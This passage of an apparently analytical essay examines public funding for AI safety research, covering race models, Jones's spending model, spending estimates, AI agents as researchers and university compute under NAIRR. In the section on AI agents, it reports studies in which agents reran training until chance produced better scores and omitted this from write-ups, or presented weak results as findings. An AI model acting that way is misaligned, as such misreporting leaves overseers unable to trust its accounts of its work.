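The fourth row equates security with safety. The two overlap when researchers study how criminals could misuse a model or steal its weights. But much of the security money goes to protecting the country from hackers and disease, with AI as one of the tools. Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research, for example, started with £8 million and is meant to improve the country's cyber defences, according to TechRadar's *UK invites allies to combat the ‘new AI arms race’*. An analyst who searched government budgets for "AI security" would count all of this money as safety funding.

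The last row has a precedent in Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), which applied that label to the whole package in its headline. The package includes a chip design academy and investments in AI companies.

Safety's share of public AI funding depends as much on what the total includes as on what is labelled safety. If the £2 billion that Britain promised for AI in 2025 is added to the £621 million, the Institute's £120 million falls from 19% of the total to about 5%. This figure is also rough, because the two totals may overlap and the calculation leaves out the Institute's earlier funding. Some capabilities funding is hard to classify too. A grant to use AI in the search for new materials, for example, may not make AI itself more capable. If a rule reserved a fixed share of public AI money for safety, officials could meet much of the target by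 renaming existing programmes.

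## The case for public funding, and how much is proposed

A government that wants to put more money into safety research needs a reason to use public money and some idea of how much. Economists worked out the usual reason long before anyone applied it to AI. Richard Nelson made the argument for basic science in 1959, and Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, extended it to invention in general. Arrow gives three reasons to expect private firms to do too little research:

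- Research is risky, and nobody can fully insure against failure, because the insurance would weaken the incentive to succeed.
- The firm that pays for a result can't keep all the benefit. If it finds that one metal resists heat, other inventors will test similar metals, and no workable patent law could charge them all.
- A result costs the same to produce however many people use it. Society gains most if everyone gets it free, but then its producer earns nothing.

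Research results are also hard to sell. Buyers can't judge a result without seeing it, and once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results are mostly used in other research.

In economics, a spillover is the part of a research result's value that goes to people who didn't pay for it. The result is a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and its owner can't easily stop people who haven't paid from using it.

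Suppose a new test for hidden dangers in AI models would cost $10 million to develop. It would be worth $4 million to each of five AI companies and $20 million to the public, because the public would suffer fewer accidents.

Total value = (5 × 4) + 20 = $40 million

The test is worth four times its cost, but no company will spend $10 million to gain $4 million. The five companies could pay $2 million each and all come out ahead. However, if one refused and the other four paid $2.5 million each, it would get the test for free. Companies do sometimes cooperate, as the members of the Frontier Model Forum did with their small safety fund. But even if all five cooperated, they would turn down the test if it cost $25 million, because it is worth only $20 million to them, though it is worth $40 million in total.

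Charging a fee for the test creates a different problem. Suppose each company's use of it brings $4 million of the public benefit. If the fee deters one company, society loses $8 million, although letting that company use the test would have cost almost nothing.

Capabilities research has spillovers too. For example, DeepSeek's published method for handling long texts helps its rivals. The spillover argument supports public money for many kinds of basic research, and it is stronger when more of the value goes to people who aren't customers. It is therefore weak for reliability work, which mostly benefits customers, and much stronger for research on whether a future model might deceive its testers.

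Public money may also replace private money. If the test were worth $12 million to one company, the company would develop it anyway, and a public grant would save it $10 million without producing new research. If $100 million in grants led companies to cut their own safety work by $30 million, the public would get $70 million of extra research. There seems to be no good measurement of this effect for AI safety. The Cooperative AI Foundation's "philanthropic fit" criterion is a sensible precaution against it.

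In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson revisited his own paper and Arrow's. He still agreed with most of his paper, but he had come to think that treating universities as a remedy for market failure was too simple. Universities and public laboratories have their own practices, above all a stronger commitment to publishing everything they find. He had also learned that most modern university research is in fields with practical aims, such as cancer research and computer science. The practical aims of safety research are therefore not a reason to leave it to industry.

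Some economists distrust all public funding of research. The Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* argues that government control makes science serve political ends, and cites the red tape and neglect of basic research in the Soviet Union. The Soviet example is stronger evidence against central planning than against grants that scientists award to one another. But it would be more relevant under the proposed American rule that would let political appointees choose among research proposals.

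Arrow cited a colleague's view that governments avoid risky research and centralise too much. He suggested a wider mix of contracts, including some with individual researchers and some with institutes that industry, government and philanthropy would fund.

### A race between developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give another reason to expect too little safety. Their mathematical model describes several teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these assumptions:

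- Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1.
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. If μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each of the others, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

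Armstrong and colleagues look for the safety level at which no team would gain by changing its own choice. The calculation is simplest if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is better than losing by s × e, because the rival's AI might have caused a disaster anyway. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won without the cut. The gain and the cost balance when

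s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The table compares this case with others, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity e | Importance of skill μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
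| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in these examples. Knowledge of capabilities also raises it, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a strong rival close behind can't slow down without risking its lead.

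The model leaves out safety research, but it is easy to add. Suppose a public laboratory finds a way to make precautions slow teams down half as much, and gives it to every team. Each team's score becomes c − s/2, which ranks the teams in the same order as 2c − s. This has the same effect as doubling μ, so the risk moves from the first row of the table to the last and falls in all three columns. A company would have little reason to share such a method with rivals when it could use it to get ahead of them.

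Research can also make the race worse. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e. A result that helps the second team catch up shrinks the lead, so the leader takes fewer precautions. Public funders should therefore worry about safety projects that also speed up capabilities. If the $10 million test also did $15 million of this kind of harm, its net value would fall from $40 million to $25 million, and it would still be worth funding, but it would not be if the harm reached $35 million. Nobody can measure this harm precisely, but the National Science Foundation's old rule against projects that improve safety mainly by improving ordinary performance would exclude the clearest cases.

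The percentages in the table are illustrative. Real companies may share a market for years instead of running one race, and precautions don't always slow them down. A commenter on LessWrong's *ai arms race* page pointed out that a team may need some safety for its system to work at all. This applies to the reliability work that customers already pay for, but less to precautions against a disaster that has not yet happened.

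### Independence, liability and who pays

Public money can also pay for researchers who don't need a company's approval. A company that finds its new model hiding dangerous abilities has a commercial reason to delay or play down the finding. Donors who own AI shares and governments that want a strong AI industry have their own interests too, so an independent field needs several kinds of funder. Universities can add to that independence by protecting their researchers' freedom to publish.

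The usual reply is that companies know their own systems best. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) proposes using that knowledge by having developers present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. Experts employed by governments would check it. The paper also proposes giving outside auditors access to a model's inner workings from the start of its development. Outsiders can find important problems with much less access. Betley and colleagues, for example, discovered the effect of training on insecure code by paying to fine-tune GPT-4o.

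Perhaps the law could make companies pay for safety instead of taxpayers. Bengio and colleagues favour holding developers liable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. In the example of the $10 million test, suppose each of the five companies became liable for a fifth of the public's $20 million. The test would then be worth $8 million to each company, which is still less than it costs, so each would still prefer to wait for another to develop it. But the five would have a much stronger reason to share the cost. Liability also works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

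Regulation could require companies to use a good test once it exists. An essay from the blog The Counterfactual argues that, without legislation, adopting safety advances is effectively optional for companies. If so, research alone might never produce the $20 million public benefit. Regulation also depends on research, because a law can't require a test that doesn't exist yet.

A tax would let companies pay for safety research that independent researchers carry out. Jones (2025) ends *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by asking whether governments should tax GPUs and spend the revenue on safety research. A 1% tax on OpenAI's 2026 compute spending alone would raise about $500 million, close to the total that the philanthropic funders in Manifund's table gave in 2025.

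### The call for one-third

All of this supports doing more safety research than the market provides, but it doesn't establish how much more. Arrow thought a government could at best estimate future returns from past ones, and nobody has measured such returns for AI safety.

In *Science* in May 2024, Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. The 25 signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, the economist and psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and researchers from the United States, China, Europe and Canada. They argued that making models bigger would not by itself solve the main safety problems, and they cited estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. The paper gives no calculation for the one-third figure, so it is best read as a judgement that safety should be a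 major part of AI research.

Their broad definition of safety covers reliable behaviour in new situations, interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities, work on bias, and defences against cyberattacks and biological threats that involve AI. This breadth affects how easily a government can meet the target. Britain's four security programmes get two-thirds of its October 2026 package. If all their work counted as defence against such attacks and threats, Britain would already have reached twice the target.

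The target is harder for companies to meet. Anthropic's published compute figure is compatible with a safety share of about 6–12% of its whole research budget, so the company would have to multiply that share by about three to six.

### Jones's model of how much to spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, approached the question using the value governments already place on human life. American agencies use about $10 million per life when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones also compared AI with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of Americans. The country gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response.

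In the model, a typical person divides income y between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk. The risk comes once, after about ten years, and kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. The person chooses x to get the highest value of

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, V is the value of the rest of life, and β reduces that value because it lies in the future. Spending is at its best level when one more dollar would cost as much satisfaction now as it would add in expected life. Jones rewrites this condition as

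s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × L

where s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and L is the value of the rest of life in years of consumption. Jones starts with cautious round numbers: 0.01 for η, 1% for the risk and 180 for L ($10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000). Multiplying them gives 0.018, so a society should spend about 1.8% of its income.

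The full calculation needs a formula for how spending reduces risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

Some of the risk, (1 − φ) × δ₀, remains whatever people spend. The rest shrinks towards zero at a speed set by α, with each extra dollar doing slightly less than the one before. The model uses these inputs:

| Input | Main case | Range in the simulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of extinction without spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
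| Share of the risk that spending can remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk comes | 10 | 5–20 |
| Value placed on future generations | none | none |

With the main inputs, α is 6.93 and the removable risk is 0.5%. The rest of life is worth 122 years of consumption instead of 180, because people will be ten years older and the benefit lies in the future. The best share then solves

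e^(6.93s) = 6.93 × 0.005 × 122 × (1 − s)² = 4.23 × (1 − s)²

The two sides are equal when s is 15.8%. Jones then changes one input at a time:

| Case | Best share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
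| Value of a life is $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Risk comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Some value placed on future generations | 29.5% | 0.56% |

In the main case, the best amount falls to zero if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective. Jones ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges above. The best share of GDP averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

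These shares look too high. The equation in the March 2025 draft they come from appears to compare the whole benefit with a single year of spending, although the spending lasts ten years. In the main case, people give up 15.8% of their income for ten years, or about 1.6 years' income in total. The risk falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about 0.4 years' income (0.0033 × 122), so the cost is four times the benefit.

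Counting all ten years of spending divides the 4.23 by ten. The best share then falls to zero in every row of the table except the last, where it is about 5%. With the other main inputs unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the best share is about 8% of GDP. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so a reader who trusts that survey can still arrive at a very large share. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, still puts the justified amount at 1% of GDP or more in most scenarios.

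The results also depend heavily on ξ, the effectiveness of spending, which nobody has measured. With the main value of 50%, the first $1 billion would remove only about 0.002% of the removable risk. If that money paid for basic tests and methods that don't exist yet, it might reduce the risk far more than the model implies. Jones's figures also cover every way of reducing the risk, including security and slower deployment, so even a correct figure would not be a budget for research alone.

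### The proposals against present spending

Nobody publishes a total for spending on AI safety research. The next table gives a rough range for 2026, in billions of dollars, based on figures given earlier.

| | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Philanthropy | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Governments | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Anthropic's own safety research | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI's own safety research | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| Total for safety | 2.1 | 8.0 |
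| Research at the two companies, plus the outside safety money | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| Safety's share | 4% | 15% |

The low figure for philanthropy is based on funders giving no more than in 2025, and the high one on Manifund's forecast. The government figures are guesses, since Britain has not said how many years its new money will last. Anthropic's research budget is about $20 billion a year at the rate of early 2026, and the share that goes to safety is assumed to be 5.6% or 11.6%. OpenAI's research budget is estimated at $30 billion, assuming that 60% of its compute goes to research, as at Anthropic in 2025. OpenAI's safety share is assumed to be 1% in the low case and 11.6%, Anthropic's upper figure, in the high case.

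Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are missing from the table. If they spend another $50 billion on research and 1% of it on safety, the low estimate of safety's share falls to about 3%. Other AI research gets roughly 6 to 40 times as much money as safety research, and most of the uncertainty comes from what companies don't publish.

One-third of the roughly $50 billion in the table would be about $17 billion, or two to eight times present safety spending. Jones's figures are much larger. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) puts 1% of American GDP at about $290 billion a year. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, so the title claims a gap of more than a thousandfold.) That $290 billion is nearly six times the two companies' total research spending and roughly 35 to 140 times the safety total. At Anthropic's staff costs, it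 would pay for about 240,000 people.

### Whether the field could use the money

A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of extra money it can spend well. The essay from The Counterfactual argues that safety research could not absorb billions of dollars, because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. It puts the number of grant-makers in the whole field at 30 to 60 and reports that three people at Coefficient Giving awarded $140 million for technical safety in one year. It also says that training programmes produce plenty of researchers but too few managers, recruiters and fundraisers. Stressing the limits of research helps the essay's case for spending billions on media campaigns and lobbying instead, but Coefficient Giving also describes staff time as its main constraint.

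Other evidence suggests that money is still scarce in places. The British Alignment Project, the AI Safety Fund and grantmaking.ai all turned away most of their applicants. Many of the rejected projects were probably weak, but some very likely deserved support. The number of safety papers from outside the dedicated safety organisations has also grown, which suggests that many machine learning researchers will work on safety when they can.

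If the number of researchers were fixed, extra money would mostly raise their pay. A funder that doubled the salaries of 600 people would spend twice as much for the same research. Funders could avoid this by attracting people from capabilities work. The Counterfactual estimates that most senior capabilities researchers earn $500,000 to $1 million a year, so hiring 1,000 of them at that pay would cost $0.5–1 billion a year. Philanthropy could afford that in 2026 if Manifund's forecast is right. Each hire would also take someone away from capabilities research, at least until the company found a replacement.

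AI systems might relieve the shortage of researchers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two research questions from unpublished papers. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, which is close to safety research. An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 of model credits, additional GPU credits and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the work as if for a leading conference.

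They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible ideas, much like the human authors' ideas, but tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up too early and presented weak negative results as findings. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent.

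The agents did much better at the engineering. They repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, though most of the study's co-authors had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. One agent also found that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misaligned more broadly, a small result that interested the experts and bears on the work of Betley and colleagues. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same weaknesses. Two questions are a very small sample, however. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own views on how to answer the questions.

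In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) set a more measurable task. They gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for slower training, and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups mostly or entirely left this out. Two newer models didn't fully match the human method either, although they had probably seen it during training.

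AI agents get better results when a computer can score their work. Kirgis and colleagues list an experiment in which agents improved a way of training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, and beat a human baseline. This kind of training matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. But many safety questions have no reliable score, and Ren and colleagues found that some popular safety scores mostly measure general ability.

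AI may soon do more of this work. Developers have already replaced the models in both studies with stronger ones. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for the evaluation organisation METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Other recent tests still found gaps. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers as favourable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

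Agents that can do the engineering but can't reliably choose or judge the research make experienced researchers more valuable to a funder. Each attempt like those of Kirgis and colleagues costs $3,000, excluding GPUs, so the yearly cost of one Anthropic employee would pay for 400 of them. If an expert needed two days to check each paper, checking all 400 would take 800 working days, more than three years of one person's time.

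## Computing power for universities

Researchers need chips to run their experiments, and those at universities usually have few. Allen and Taufer note that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI found none that came from academia. The compute used to train such models was doubling roughly every five months.

Building large models is only one part of AI research. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied papers on foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. From 2022 to 2024, eight leading conferences accepted 4,851 of these papers with a senior author at a university and 1,425 with one at a company. University researchers write most of the papers, often about models that companies trained.

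### Four GPUs

The usual figure for a university researcher's share of computing comes from Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*. They surveyed academic AI researchers for three weeks in April 2024 and asked what each person could use for a single project. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped researchers could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. The survey also found that:

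- 85% had no budget for renting computing from a cloud company
- 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's computing at 3 out of 5 or lower
- 41% had no way to run one job across several machines
- 10% had access to Nvidia's H100, then the newest data-centre chip

Khandelwal and colleagues recruited only 50 people, at 35 institutions, by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. About 60% were PhD students. People frustrated by a lack of chips may have been more willing to answer. But two later studies that used different methods also found about four GPUs. Hao and colleagues found a median of four among accepted papers. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted hardware details from papers on language processing. Their median for 2025 was 1,248 trillion operations per second at peak, equal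 to four of Nvidia's older A100 chips.

Both later studies include company papers and depend on what authors disclose. Only about a sixth of the papers Hao and colleagues examined gave the number of GPUs. Among authors whose own accounts could be compared with their papers, 46% had used more GPUs than the paper stated, partly for experiments they left out.

Four GPUs running without a break for a year provide

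4 × 24 × 365 = 35,040 GPU-hours

If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak, the year's total is

35,040 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP

This is a high estimate, because few respondents had H100s and hardly anyone can keep four chips busy all year. Four A100s at the same efficiency would do about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP in a year. The next table uses GPU-hours and ignores differences between chips.

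| Project | GPU-hours | Time on four GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-1B, a small open model, with efficient methods | 1,700 | 18 days |
| *OpenMHC*, including unpublished experiments | 3,600 | 38 days |
| Pythia-6.9B, with efficient methods | 16,000 | 170 days |
| Olmo 3 (hours available to the project) | 1.4 million | 40 years |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 6 million | 171 years |

Measured in FLOP, the Apertus run would take about 130 years, because its chips did less useful work per second than the calculation assumes.

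The Pythia figures come from Khandelwal and colleagues, who wanted to know whether universities could pre-train models at all. With ordinary settings, Pythia-1B would take 41 days on four A100s. They reduced this to 18 days with faster software and the best combination of three ways to save memory:

- dividing the model's training data structures among the chips, so that each chip stores only a part
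- discarding some intermediate results and calculating them again when needed
- moving some of the numbers to the computer's ordinary memory

The memory they saved let each chip process more examples at once, which sometimes more than made up for the extra work. The 18-day estimate may still be too optimistic. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps and multiplied to estimate the time for the full run. By their count of the FLOP required, the four chips would have to run at about 98% of their peak speed for the whole period. The Apertus run reached about a third of peak speed, so either the count is too high or a real run would take longer.

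Most respondents used their GPUs for work that needs less compute than pre-training large models. Between 70% and 80% fine-tuned models, ran them or trained small ones, and 57% analysed models. Only 17% pre-trained models, all with under a billion parameters. A good deal of safety research fits within these limits. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model usually take up about 140 gigabytes, so four A100s with 80 gigabytes each can hold them and leave room for experiments. A 400-billion-parameter model needs about 800 gigabytes and won't fit without heavy compression. This makes it harder to study effects like the one Betley and colleagues found, which was much stronger in the more capable OpenAI models.

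Researchers also have to wait for GPUs. One respondent reported queues of two to three days, and another said that they grew much longer before conference deadlines. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, describes typical campus systems as having a few hundred data-centre GPUs, shared by many departments. Some researchers avoid the queue by working with companies that have tens of thousands of GPUs, but they can't always publish the results. This is a serious drawback for anyone who studies the faults of a company's models.

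At $2 a GPU-hour, renting four GPUs for a year costs about $70,000. In September 2024 a machine with four H100s cost about $130,000, so a group that used it constantly would recover the price in under two years, not counting electricity and staff. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of eight A100s at less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. This helps explain why so few universities rent. But a university that buys a machine can't add capacity for one large experiment and drop it afterwards, and the hardware becomes outdated quickly.

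These sums are small compared with what AI companies spend. Renting four GPUs for a year for each of 1,000 safety researchers would cost about $70 million, a little over 1% of what Anthropic may have spent on research compute in the third quarter of 2026.

### Who supplies NAIRR

The main American response to the shortage is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024, under an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order a year later, but his administration's AI Action Plan supported NAIRR, and the pilot continued.

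NAIRR is mostly a broker. It doesn't own one big computer, but matches researchers with machines, cloud credits, data and models that others provide. NSF lists 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies, non-profits and other partners. These were some of the outside pledges for the pilot:

| Supplier | Pledge |
| --- | --- |
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, including $24 million of cloud computing |
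| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits |
| Voltage Park | one million GPU-hours |
| EleutherAI | 100,000 GPU-hours to train a model for science |
| OpenAI | up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and effects on society |
| Anthropic | access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change |

Voltage Park's million GPU-hours would run four GPUs for about 28 years, or supply a sixth of the Apertus training run. Donors can also withdraw or pause their contributions. Michael and Middelkoop's September 2025 guide for applicants, *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, lists the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause".

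The publicly funded machines are a steadier source. Michael and Middelkoop list five systems with a total of 1,360 H100s or similar chips, besides many older ones. If all 1,360 ran all year, they would provide

1,360 × 8,760 ≈ 11.9 million GPU-hours

That is about enough to train Apertus twice. Shared equally among 900 teams, it would give each about 13,000 GPU-hours, or four and a half months on four GPUs. The real amount would be lower, because other programmes allocate time on some of the same machines. With these chips, NAIRR can therefore relieve many small shortages or support a few large projects, but not both.

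### From application to allocation

Researchers and teachers at American universities, non-profits and public laboratories can apply, and so can small companies with federal grants, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. They have to work in the United States but usually needn't be citizens. A full request goes through these steps:

1. The applicant writes up to three pages on the scientific goal, the computing required, any technical help needed and the team's experience.
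2. At least two reviewers assess the request in a monthly round. They ask whether it fits NAIRR's priorities, whether the method is feasible, whether the team is ready to start and whether it needs NAIRR at all.
3. A committee with a member from every supplier matches the approved projects to machines or credits. It may reduce the amount or offer a different system.
4. Successful applicants get access one to three weeks after the decision. They have up to 12 months to use it, and must share their results openly and report on progress.

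The third step lets companies see research that may concern their own products. Applicants who want only government resources can ask to be hidden from the other suppliers. This helps protect researchers who plan to expose a weakness in a company's model, but they also give up that company's credits.

In its 2024 call, Argonne promised a decision by the end of the month for requests that arrived by the 15th. By September 2025, Michael and Middelkoop were telling applicants to allow up to three months. Under a newer start-up scheme for smaller needs, applicants get a decision within two weeks and access to one system for up to three months.

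According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, requests have no fixed upper limit, but applicants have to justify the amount. Michael and Middelkoop give an example of a poor request, in which the applicant asks for 18,000 hours on machines with four GPUs each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The applicant cites earlier experiments that took 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours but never shows how many new ones the project needs. In a better example, a team plans 200 training runs and cites its own finding that one run takes 500 hours on an A100. The team splits the work between two kinds of chip and asks for 50,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's, enough to run four GPUs for nearly a year and a half.

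Some projects also receive help from specialists. In June 2025 the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center received extra NSF money to assign one to each of the 30 NAIRR projects on its Bridges-2 system. A small university may need this help as much as the chips, because it may have nobody who knows how to run a job on a supercomputer.

### What the pilot achieved

In May 2024 the National AI Research Resource pilot gave computing time to its first 35 projects, 27 on NSF-funded systems and eight on Department of Energy systems. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) mentions work on the safety of language models, privacy, medical images, permafrost and farm pests. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects* reported that reviewers had approved 50 projects, but there weren't enough resources for all of them.

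The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states, in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

Individual researchers describe clear benefits. A group working on epilepsy diagnosis told Government Technology that training its language model now took days instead of weeks. A researcher at Middle Tennessee State University used the Pittsburgh centre to develop farm robots because the work needed more computing than the campus had. Both are success stories from people who received help, so they don't show what the average project gained. NSF could learn more by comparing the first 35 projects with the 15 or so that reviewers approved but NAIRR couldn't supply with computing.

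NAIRR may also do little for universities that are already behind. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at top research universities (the American "R1" class) made up about 71% of the users of the older national systems from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. This doesn't prove unfair treatment, because those universities also employ many of the researchers who need large computers, but it does show that opening a system to everyone doesn't spread its use evenly. Applicants have to know that the system exists, test the software and estimate the computing hours they need, which is easier with experienced colleagues nearby. There seem to be no comparable figures for NAIRR.

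### The operations centre and the bill

In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR Operations Center. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Its staff will run a single website for applications, coordinate the suppliers, train users and move the pilot's work into a permanent service. NSF also wants the centre to work with new state and regional computing hubs.

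The award comes to $7 million a year and pays for organisation and support, not large numbers of chips. At $2 a GPU-hour, the whole $35 million would rent 17.5 million GPU-hours, enough for about three Apertus runs. In its 2023 final report, the task force that designed NAIRR proposed $2.6 billion over six years, or more than $400 million a year. The comparison isn't exact, because other budgets pay for NSF's supercomputers, but NAIRR has so far grown without the large dedicated fund its designers wanted.

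NAIRR also has no law establishing it, so NSF could end it. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, but NSF kept it going. From April 2025, NSF cancelled many existing grants that the administration considered too focused on diversity, including some on detecting deepfakes.

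A bill called the CREATE AI Act would put NAIRR into law. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), dated 22 June, contains these main provisions:

- NSF's director must establish NAIRR if the director judges the pilot successful.
- Universities, non-profits, federal agencies and small companies with federal funding may use it. They must be based in the United States and may not operate in certain countries of concern.
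- NSF may charge fees but must offer a free tier, whose size depends on the money Congress provides and on expected costs and demand.
- The organisation that runs NAIRR must publish a yearly report on its performance and resources.

The bill specifies no sum of money and reserves nothing for safety research, though it requires training for new users to cover the safety and trustworthiness of AI, among other subjects. If Congress passed the bill without funding NAIRR, the program would be harder to abolish but wouldn't have any more chips, and its free tier could be very small.

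The bill does not appear to have passed the House. The Science Committee approved AI legislation on 25 June, including a measure to make the federal AI standards centre permanent (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). By 17 September, committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The House then went home until after the November elections (McDaniel, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, 2026). A bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 has to start again.

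NSF's current award for ACCESS, the programme that gives out time on the older national systems, ends soon after, in 2027. Many researchers use ACCESS for work unrelated to AI, so they too depend on how NSF sets up the permanent service.

### One large machine, or a plan for one

Switzerland and Britain chose a more concentrated design. A Swiss respondent told Khandelwal and colleagues about a plan to give the country's universities a shared system, and they checked and found that it has 10,000 GPUs. Running all year, these provide about 88 million GPU-hours. The team behind Apertus could therefore use six million on one model, about 7% of a year's supply. In the United States, the same request would take half a year's output from all five of NAIRR's newest public systems.

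Britain's AI Research Resource is also built around publicly funded supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation, four times as many as NAIRR's public systems had that September. It could in theory supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year. In 2023 the government promised its safety institute, now the AI Security Institute, priority access to the new machines. This supports safety research unusually directly, but it favours the government's own staff over university groups.

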